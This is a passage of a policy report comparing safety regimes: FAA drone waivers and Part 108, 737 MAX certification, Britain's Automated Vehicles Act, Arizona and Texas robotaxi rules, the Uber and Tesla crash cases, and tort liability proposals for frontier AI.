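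Under this proposal, a delivery company would have to move up to a certificate before its fleet exceeded 100 active drones. California's deployment permits have no similar requirement.

The most disputed part concerns right of way. Under Part 107, drones give way to everyone. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that some crewed aircraft would instead have to give way to drones if they didn't broadcast their position. Exceptions would protect aircraft near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas.

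The proposal has taken a long time.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | The FAA sets up an advisory committee on BVLOS flight |
| 10 March 2022 | The committee recommends a general rule |
| September 2024 | The FAA misses Congress's deadline for a proposal |
| June 2025 | President Trump orders a proposal within 30 days |
| 7 August 2025 | The FAA publishes the proposal |
| January 2026 | The FAA reopens public comments on right of way and position broadcasting |
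| 10 July 2026 | The White House begins reviewing the final rule |
| 7 December 2026 | The FAA misses Congress's deadline for the final rule |

Congress had given the FAA 16 months from the proposal to finish the rule, but Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that it was still under White House review on 8 December. The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, wants the rule published immediately, with clear terms for companies that already hold waivers. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wants the FAA to revise the proposal and take comments again before finishing it. AOPA argues that drones should be able to detect every aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position.

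### What the waivers taught

The FAA describes its approach as "crawl-walk-run", in which small early operations produced data and informed its safety protocols. On this account, each waiver was a small experiment, and the general rule had to wait for the results. Michael Robbins of the industry group AUVSI complained to Congress in 2025 about slow progress on BVLOS and other parts of the 2024 aviation law. The process looks more like a queue than an experiment, because companies applied for exceptions one by one during the nearly 41 months between the advisory committee's report and the proposed rule.

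The best test of these accounts is BEYOND, a programme that the FAA began in October 2020 to move BVLOS flight from waivers to established rules. Eight lead participants, among them the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and the city of Reno, flew drones with private companies and sent the FAA their data. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that they made 70,563 flights in the first phase, which ended in 2024, and that 48,383 of these were BVLOS.

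Despite those large figures, the flights gave the FAA little of the information it needed. A company that has to pay observers along the route gains little from flying beyond sight, so the rule depends on whether technology can replace them. When the inspector general audited the programme, participants had made more than 44,000 BVLOS flights, but fewer than 763 of them, less than 2%, had gone without an observer. Two participants had made 95% of the BVLOS flights.

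Even if none of the 763 flights had a near miss, they would prove little. By the rule of three, which bounded the crash rate of a car with a clean record, the true rate could still be as high as 3/763, or about one near miss in 250 flights. At that rate, a company whose 100 drones each made 20 flights a day could have eight near misses a day. The other 43,000 flights tested batteries, radio links and navigation, but they provide little evidence of how well a drone avoids aircraft on its own, because a person was watching the sky.

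The data also had errors. The FAA's records showed one operator flying with observers, but the operator said it had flown without them, so the true number of flights without observers may be higher. The auditors found other operators listed under the wrong programme. They concluded that the FAA wasn't using comprehensive data to inform its rules and didn't combine the data its offices held.

The waivers had produced even less usable evidence. GAO found in 2023 that the FAA analysed waiver applications mainly to see how quickly it processed them. The FAA's database had no field for marking the more complex operations, and staff recorded that information in a notes field they couldn't search. When GAO asked for data on individual applications, officials said this would take a lot of coding. An earlier test programme had ended in October 2020 after more than 21,000 flights, but the BVLOS committee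 never received its final report.

The FAA has a good reply to the charge of delay. Its officials told GAO that they couldn't write a workable rule until industry had agreed on a standard for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and that sensors were still too heavy or used too much power for small drones. Writing the rule in 2022 might have meant guessing. In August 2026 the Department of Transportation said that operational and safety data from BEYOND had informed the coming rule.

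The main dispute over Part 108 is about aircraft that don't broadcast their position, which the waivers produced the least evidence about. Most BVLOS waivers rely on ADS-B, which can't detect these aircraft. Gliders, balloons, and some crop dusters, helicopters and military aircraft don't have to broadcast. The FAA has allowed a few trials of other sensors, approving cameras, microphones and radar for at least one operator each. If it had asked more waiver holders to test these sensors and report which aircraft the sensors missed, it might have had better evidence on whether drones could detect every aircraft themselves. Instead, the proposed rule would deal with much of the problem by making some crewed aircraft give way to drones.

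The FAA's staff did learn from the waivers which conditions they were willing to accept. This was useful, and it helps explain why the terms became standard and delivery approvals became faster. But it didn't require much measurement of risk, and for the BVLOS rule the industry's account fits the evidence better. The FAA resembled the agencies that McCray, Oye and Petersen found collecting evidence without using it to revise their rules. BEYOND's second phase runs until 2029. According to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026), it will test drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

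### The four questions

1. **How fast did the regime act on new evidence?** It can act very quickly against one operator. The FAA can cancel a waiver at any time, and Flying Lion must stop flying as soon as it safely can if it breaks any condition. Good news travels fairly fast too, since Flying Lion's current waiver replaced one that it had applied for earlier in 2026. Changing the general rule is much slower. More than ten years after Part 107, the FAA still hasn't finished the rule for BVLOS flight.

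2. **How finely could it adjust?** More finely than California. A waiver can set a different height for a pipeline, a building site and a power station, and the FAA can change one operator's terms without touching anyone else's. The price is staff time, because officials have to review every variation. Part 108 would save much of that work by using broad classes of fleet size, weight and population density, and a careful operator just outside a class would have less room to argue its own case.

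3. **Who held the evidence?** The operators held the flight records, and the FAA held thousands of applications that it couldn't easily search. The 2025 audit recommended a single searchable store for all BVLOS flight data. The FAA agreed and planned to carry out all the auditors' recommendations by 31 May 2026. It needs that store whether or not Part 108 takes effect, because neither a waiver nor a permit helps other operators if nobody compares the results.

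4. **Did it loosen as well as tighten?** Mostly it loosened. Night flight became routine, the common height limit seems to have doubled, and operators can now fly without observers on terms that many others already use. The operator usually has to ask, however, and the FAA proposed the general BVLOS rule only after Congress and the President had both set deadlines. Waivers also tighten by default. When one expires, its holder goes back to the ordinary Part 107 limits unless the FAA renews it, whereas California's deployment permits never expire.

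## Approval before use in aviation and in Britain's self-driving law

A waiver sets where and how one operator can fly a drone. The FAA decides whether the aircraft itself is sound through a much older method, type certification, in which it approves a design before the aircraft can enter ordinary service. Few transport regimes come closer to pure ex ante licensing. According to DroneDJ's *Matternet M2 first delivery drone to receive FAA design safety approval* (2022), the approval covers the aircraft and all its parts, including engines, propellers and control stations, and extends to every aircraft built to the same design.

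The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which requirements apply, then on the tests and calculations that will show whether the design meets them. The manufacturer does most of the work and the FAA checks it.

### A certificate for a delivery drone

The FAA wrote most of its design rules for aircraft with people on board. For a design that doesn't fit those rules, it can write tailored requirements called airworthiness criteria. O'Connor notes in *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* that the FAA proposed criteria for ten drones in 2020. One was the Californian company Matternet's M2, a 9.5-kilogram delivery drone that can carry 2 kilograms for 20 kilometres.

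The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) proposed requiring Matternet to show by test, among other things, that its drone could regain its control link after losing it, that the drone's electrical system could power everything on board, and that the pilot could safely end a flight early.

The rest of the evidence comes mainly from flying. The maker of an airliner has to analyse how each important part might fail. For small drones, the FAA replaced much of that analysis with durability and reliability testing, in which the company flies the drone for many hours in the conditions it will meet in service. The tests cover its heaviest load, longest routes, wind, heat, cold and darkness, and each pilot flies as many drones as the company plans to use per pilot. The drone fails the test if a fault makes it crash, go out of control, leave its planned area, or make an emergency landing outside the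 designated sites.

By the rule of three, the true failure rate after 1,000 hours without a failure could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred drones flying five hours a day each would average one or two failures a day. The FAA can accept this kind of evidence only because a small drone does limited damage. A 2020 standard from the industry body ASTM limits the method to electric drones flying at up to 400 feet, away from open-air crowds and icing, with no more than 20 aircraft per pilot.

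The FAA first planned to base the amount of testing on how many people lived below the routes. In its 2022 criteria for another drone, it based the testing on the operating limits in the applicant's plan. The certificate therefore approves a design for a described use, much as a California permit approves a car for its operational design domain.

Matternet announced its certificate on 7 September 2022, after what Matternet (2022) called a four-year evaluation. The final criteria for the M2 had appeared only that February, so the company spent most of those years without knowing the exact requirements. Wing applied on 19 September 2018, and the criteria for its Hummingbird drone took effect more than five years later, on 12 February 2024, according to the FAA's 2024 notice. The FAA had not yet decided whether the drone met them.

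The certificate also didn't give anyone permission to make deliveries. The FAA approves a drone's design separately from its operation, which requires approvals such as waivers, exemptions and operating certificates. Here the operational approvals came first. Matternet's drones had been making paid deliveries of medical supplies with UPS under an exemption since 2019, Aerospace America reported. For three years, conditions on the operation served the purpose that type certification serves for an airliner, while the company gathered experience. The proposed Part 108 would go further and drop the type certificate for drones like this.

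### Odds of one in a billion

Airliners get much deeper scrutiny. Their makers rank possible failures by severity, and the worst failures must be the rarest.

| Class of failure | Possible result | Acceptable frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, and perhaps injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
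| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | About 1 in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

No manufacturer can demonstrate the last figure by flying. By the rule of three, that would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, taking backups into account. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This lets a regulator estimate the risk of events too rare to observe, which test miles in California cannot do.

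The calculation depends on classifying the failure correctly. If the manufacturer classifies a catastrophic failure as only major, the rules will permit a design that relies on a single part.

### The 737 MAX and its flight control software

A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate. Regulators then focus their review on the changes, and older parts can often stay under older rules. Otherwise, every modest improvement would need a full new review, and airlines would keep flying the older version for longer.

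The FAA certified Boeing's first 737 in 1967. On 8 March 2017 it granted an amended certificate for the first 737 MAX, the 12th derivative of the original, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which countered this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down.

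The first version of MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when sensors detected both a steep angle and a strong turning force, and it could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing found that it also needed the software at low speeds, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the force requirement. One faulty angle sensor could then set off MCAS, and the software could act again each time the pilots corrected it.

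Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, however, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that FAA flight test staff knew of the expanded software, while key certification engineers said they didn't.

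On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such a failure. In December its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, after China, the European Union and many others had done so.

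### Delegation and disclosure

The FAA has delegated some certification work to industry for decades. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing employees approved much of the company's own compliance on the FAA's behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. Its *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff, named five underlying problems. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists them as production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation", and Boeing's influence over its overseers. Conflicted representation refers to the delegates, who worked for Boeing while representing the FAA. The committee judged that some of them knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on.

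In preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, the committee accused Boeing of playing down that MCAS was a new system "to avoid greater FAA scrutiny and increased pilot training requirement". Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreement between angle-of-attack sensors didn't work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

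Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

In October 2019, a panel of technical experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that Boeing had never presented MCAS in its documents as one complete function to be evaluated. The information reached the FAA in pieces, and the agency had too few staff to put them together.

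Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, accepted that certification needed improvement but denied that the system was broken. Delegation is reasonable in that no agency could employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the people who know most about a design usually work for the company that made it. Airline travel also became much safer while the FAA was delegating more. But delegation works better for checking many familiar parts than for checking a new function that the company has commercial reasons to describe as minor, and the FAA had to rely on Boeing to distinguish between them.

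### The 2020 reform law and the return to service

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It made five main changes:

- Manufacturers of airliners must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and companies that interfere with these employees face penalties.
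- The FAA can't delegate approval of a novel, critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- The FAA must revise its rule on amended certificates so that reviewers consider a change's effect on the whole aircraft.
- Employees of manufacturers gain stronger protection when they report safety problems.

The disclosure duty addresses the MAX failure most directly. The duty still depends on the company recognising that information is critical, but withholding such information now breaks a specific law.

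The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service on 18 November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. Before carrying passengers again, each aircraft needed new software that compares both angle sensors and shuts MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The new MCAS acts only once for each high-angle event, and never with more force than the pilots can overcome by pulling back. Airlines also had to get the sensor alert working, separate some of the wiring to the tail, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator. European regulators did their own assessment and cleared the aircraft in January 2021.

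The FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new MAX aircraft, and later returned part of that work to the company. After the ban, the regulator attached conditions and loosened one of them as confidence recovered.

### What approval did well

Type certification has contributed to one of the best safety records in transport. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that commercial flying killed one passenger for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, it killed one for every 13.7 million, which is about one thirty-ninth of the earlier risk.

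Approval before use only partly explains aviation's safety record. Airlines and pilots also need licences, mechanics need certificates, independent investigators study accidents, and regulators issue airworthiness directives when they find a fault in service. An airworthiness directive bars an aircraft from flying unless its operator does something specific, such as replacing a part or inspecting it every 500 hours. It resembles an operational restriction on every aircraft of a type. Aviation's record depends on both deep checks before use and enforceable corrections afterwards, and both went wrong in the MAX case.

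Deep checks have been most useful for failures that engineers already understood, such as a cracked wing or an engine fire, and less useful for software that was dangerous because of how startled pilots would respond to it. They also suit designs that stay the same for years, whereas a driverless car company would have to persuade the regulator to treat nearly every software update as minor.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

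The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adapts approval before use to cars whose software and operating areas keep changing. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test", which requires that it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to step in.

The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles, written so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is tougher than a comparison with the average driver and clearer than California's test of unreasonable risk. But the Act gives no crash rate, so officials will still have to decide what evidence is enough.

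An authorisation can cover individual vehicles or a whole type. It must identify each self-driving feature and the locations and circumstances in which that feature passes the test, in effect its operational design domain. Ministers can attach further conditions.

The Act makes two kinds of company responsible. Every authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, normally its maker or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. If the vehicle can travel without a person able to take over, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. Both need a good reputation and sound finances. One company can hold both roles.

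British ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle breaks a requirement, commits a traffic offence or no longer passes the test in every place where it has permission to drive. They can also suspend the authorisation or change it temporarily if they only suspect one of these problems and plan to investigate. California's DMV needs evidence of an imminent hazard, or another listed urgent ground, to act against a deployment permit without notice.

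A single traffic offence is a low threshold, and Richard Epstein's complaint about official discretion would apply. The UK Parliament limited the power by requiring ministers, in ordinary cases, to give the company their reasons and consider its reply before using it. The company can also appeal to a tribunal, which must overturn the decision if ministers relied on a mistaken fact, broke the procedure or acted unreasonably. In California, a company makes its case to the DMV, the department that issued the order.

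The Act's duties on information are the strongest of any regime described so far. Ministers can demand documents and interviews, and search a company's premises with a warrant. A company that gives false or misleading safety information, or fails to supply what the rules require, commits a crime. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

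Ministers can also require a company to nominate an individual responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an offence over that information, the nominated individual is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. Cruise left its federal crash reports to a paralegal. A British company with a nominated individual would have a strong incentive to assign such reports to someone who knew the facts.

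The Act also requires ministers to monitor the performance of authorised vehicles, and it creates inspectors to investigate incidents, as aviation has long done.

### Pilots and missing rules in 2026

Most of this is not yet in operation. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026 and expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). The draft covers subjects such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users.

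Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the Institute of the Motor Industry objected to the draft because it sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate driverless vehicles, a gap that would surprise an aviation regulator. When MPs debated the subject on 25 November, a minister confirmed that the rules would include monitoring vehicles in use.

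The government brought one part of the Act into force early, on 15 May 2026. That part allows permits for automated passenger services, including trials of vehicles without an authorisation. Each permit must state its area, vehicles, duration and conditions. Permits can last up to five years, but the first pilots will get about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert. In the University of Warwick's *Expert comment* (2026), the university's Siddartha Khastgir described an approach in which permits start short and lengthen as confidence grows.

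A service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). This gives a city more power than San Francisco had over Cruise. However, an authority counts as having agreed if it doesn't answer a formal request within six weeks, or if it refuses without giving written reasons.

But the deadline starts only when the government asks for consent, and progress has stalled before that point. The government had promised robotaxis in London by spring 2026. Kersley (2026) reports in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* that Uber and the British company Wayve launched a service on 3 September with 12 cars, all with a driver in the front seat. The law required a driver because TfL had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. Popa (2026) writes in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the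 seat* that no company in London had finished even the first stage of the new permit process at that time.

Anonymous sources blamed TfL for failing to publish guidance on how it would decide whether to consent. Kersley found a more complicated mix of disputes inside TfL, politics at City Hall and the technology's limits. In October the guidance still had no publication date. In the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), elected members doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. They wanted the government to transfer the permit power to TfL. EconoTimes (2026) reported that they also wanted TfL to be able to cap fleet sizes under the 2027 rules. San Francisco had similarly wanted to limit Cruise's growth.

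### How far Britain differs from a staged permit

A vehicle must be authorised as meeting the full safety standard before it can drive itself in ordinary use, and the Act does not require companies to build up test miles in stages, as California does. But the standard applies place by place, so ministers could authorise a car for a few suburbs in dry weather and later add motorways or rain. They could also begin with a list of individual vehicles and later approve the whole type. Used this way, authorisation would work much like a staged permit, although a company would have to meet the same safety standard at every stage.

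The Act allows this but doesn't require it. The passenger permits are closer to true staged permits, because they let a company carry the public for a short time and in a limited area while it is still developing its vehicles. Once the rest of the Act takes effect, a commercial robotaxi service may need an authorised vehicle, a licensed operator and a passenger permit. Ministers would then have three sets of conditions to adjust. They would also have to keep officials from leaving problems for one another to solve, the way California's two agencies did.

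### The four questions

1. **How fast does the regime act on new evidence?** The FAA can ground a fleet in a day, but it took 135 days after the Lion Air crash and a second disaster before it did. Having approved the design, it treated the first crash as a problem that new instructions could manage. Good news travels slowly too, as Matternet's four years show. Britain's power to suspend on suspicion should be faster, but no minister has yet had to use it. More than two years after the Act passed, Britain has not authorised a single vehicle.

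2. **How finely can it adjust?** Airworthiness directives can be very precise, down to one part or one procedure. Amended certificates are where precision became dangerous, because the FAA reviewed the changes to the MAX in pieces. Britain can limit a vehicle by place, circumstance or feature, and can vary its conditions without withdrawing permission.

3. **Who holds the evidence?** Boeing held it, and so did Boeing employees who were supposed to be acting for the FAA. The 2020 law strengthened the duty to disclose and gave the FAA more control over those employees. British companies will hold most of the evidence as well, but their managers may face prison for hiding it. Much will depend on whether the transport department employs enough engineers to know what to ask for.

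4. **Does it loosen as well as tighten?** The FAA let the MAX fly again once Boeing had met a published list of conditions, which California's DMV has yet to give Waymo in the same detail. Approval before use is slower to relax its entry requirements, and small drones got easier terms mainly through exemptions and the proposed Part 108. British ministers can lift a suspension or widen an authorisation at any time, but nothing obliges them to review whether a condition is still needed.

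## Liability as the main control

Unlike Britain, Arizona and Texas let driverless cars onto public roads without any safety approval and left the courts to deal with whatever went wrong. American law treats driver-assistance systems in much the same way. A carmaker can sell a system such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, without a regulator's approval.

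### Arizona's open roads

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an order that let companies run automated vehicles on the state's roads, with or without anyone inside. Companies didn't have to apply. Someone in the car or elsewhere had to be able to direct its movement if necessary. According to Gizmodo, Ducey welcomed Uber's tests in 2016 "with open arms and wide open roads".

A second order, on 1 March 2018, required companies running cars with nobody inside to send the state's transport department a written statement that the cars met federal standards, could stop safely if the system failed, and had registration and insurance. The department had no process for checking these statements, and companies didn't have to send one for test cars with a person at the wheel.

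At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car with a person at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

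The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and it had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

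The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause but found that Uber's practices had contributed. The company put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, then cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed its operators, but it rarely checked the footage, even though its few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It had no safety department. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

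### After the Tempe crash

| Event | Time after the crash |
| --- | --- |
| Uber stops road tests in every city | 1 day |
| Ducey suspends Uber's tests in Arizona | 8 days |
| Herzberg's family settles with Uber | 10 days |
| A prosecutor declines to charge Uber | Almost 1 year |
| The NTSB adopts its report | 20 months |
| Prosecutors charge Vasquez with negligent homicide | 2 years 6 months |
| Vasquez pleads guilty to endangerment | 5 years 4 months |

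Fortune (2018) reported that Ducey told Uber's chief executive the crash was "an unquestionable failure to comply" with his expectation that companies would put public safety first. Arizona had imposed no conditions on Uber beyond the ordinary law, so he had no permit to suspend and instead told the transport department to stop the tests.

The lawyer for Herzberg's family confirmed the settlement with Uber but gave few details, according to KCUR's *Uber Reaches Settlement With Family Of Arizona Woman Killed By Driverless Car* (2018). Because of the settlement, no civil court ruled on whether Uber had been negligent in her death. The public learned about Uber's software from the NTSB, not from the claim, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

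Uber also avoided criminal charges. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with the company before, so the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) reviewed the evidence in their place and declined to charge Uber. Vasquez received three years of supervised probation in July 2023. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the television show, and told the judge that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)).

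After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed the software to account for people crossing in the middle of a block. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. The company resumed road testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

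These changes followed a death, a suspension, bad publicity and a federal investigation, so it's impossible to tell how much fear of lawsuits contributed. Not every company learned the lesson, either. Pennsylvania wrote testing guidance in July 2018 that drew on the Tempe crash. Arizona changed nothing, and the NTSB pointed out in November 2019 that any other company could still test there exactly as Uber had. It recommended that the state require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators.

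### Texas adds an authorisation

Under a 2017 law, Texas required only that a driverless car carry a recording device, comply with federal law, have registration and insurance, and be able to obey traffic laws. The law barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules. Texas had no permit it could revoke if a robotaxi company performed badly.

In 2025 legislators wanted to change that. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a first attempt, SB 2425, refers vaguely to "issues in the governance of AVs". EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that had blocked emergency crews. The provisions became law as part of SB 2807, which began as a bill about safety equipment on trucks, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

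Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that the authorisation is free and never expires. The applicant acknowledges in writing that its vehicles meet the legal requirements, which now include being able to stop safely if the system fails, and certifies that it has given the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. If the application is complete, the department must approve it.

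Applicants don't report test miles or submit a safety case, and the authorisation doesn't limit the area or the fleet. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the authorisation is close to a general permit. The department learns who is operating and can act later, but it doesn't judge beforehand whether a car is safe.

The department's powers after authorisation take effect slowly. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the department can suspend or restrict an authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. But it must first give the company its evidence and a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company doesn't fix the problem and certify that it has done so, the department issues a decision. The company then has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has 10 days to answer before the decision takes effect. If the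 company appeals and the state's hearings office doesn't hear the case within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

The department can act immediately only when a company fails to update its paperwork, in which case the company can lose its authorisation. A company whose cars endanger people gets time to correct them. In California, by contrast, the DMV can act immediately against an imminent hazard.

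An earlier draft of the rules, a version of SB 2425 summarised by the Senate Research Center (2025), was a little stronger. It let the department reject a company's certification if it was materially inaccurate, and consider traffic citations. SB 2807 has neither clause, but it requires the company to correct the problem as well as certify the correction, so the department could still argue that a false certificate breaks the law.

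The injury threshold may also exclude the behaviour that prompted the change. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for two minutes usually hurts nobody, and the department says it is unlikely to act on complaints below the threshold. The department would have had trouble making an order like the one California made against Waymo in November 2026, at least without first giving Waymo time to fix its software.

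Texas requires companies to state in writing that their vehicles comply with federal rules, but in an early test of these statements, the federal government did the checking. In September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. A day later, the federal car-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the vehicles complied with those rules, ABC13 Houston's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) reported.

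In *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), the Reason Foundation told state senators in August that three months was too short to evaluate the scheme. It wanted good records of the public's complaints and the department's responses. Those records would be valuable, since Texas doesn't require monthly or quarterly reports as California does.

### Benavides v. Tesla

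Robotaxi companies settle most claims quietly, so the best-documented American lawsuit over vehicle automation concerns a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

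Her family and Angulo sued Tesla and accused it of hiding or losing data and video that the car had recorded just before the crash. Their expert recovered the material. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly thought the evidence wasn't there, Michigan Public (2025) reported. California's DMV had no such expert when it depended on Cruise for recordings in 2023. A plaintiff with millions of dollars at stake has the motive and the legal power to search for missing evidence.

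In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the victims' losses, which it put at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement capped punitive damages at three times its own share, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is three times all the compensation, or $387 million, so it would not reduce the award.

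The verdict came six years and three months after the crash. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

In a July brief joined by an insurers' association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stressed that the jury had put most of the blame on McGee. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

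It's hard to find a change in Autopilot that the case produced. Tesla made its largest safety change in December 2023, 20 months before the verdict. After a federal investigation, it recalled about two million cars to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive. The lawsuit was already under way and may have added to the pressure, but Tesla hasn't credited it. The award alone wouldn't force a redesign, since it equals less than one day of Tesla's 2024 revenue of about $98 billion.

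A defender of liability would point to the verdict's possible effect on carmakers other than Tesla. The financial analyst Dan Ives said the verdict would send "shock waves" through the industry, and other carmakers now know that a jury may hold them partly responsible when a driver misuses their system. If this makes them more careful, the change will be hard to observe, because companies seldom explain their design decisions in public.

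### Weil's plan for catastrophic risk

Some legal scholars want liability to play a much larger role in governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, under which people sue over injuries, as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that AI developers impose risks on outsiders, and that liability addresses this directly by making developers pay for those risks.

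In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil sees two main faults in existing law. Victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. He proposes strict liability to fix the first. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which the law already treats as abnormally dangerous.

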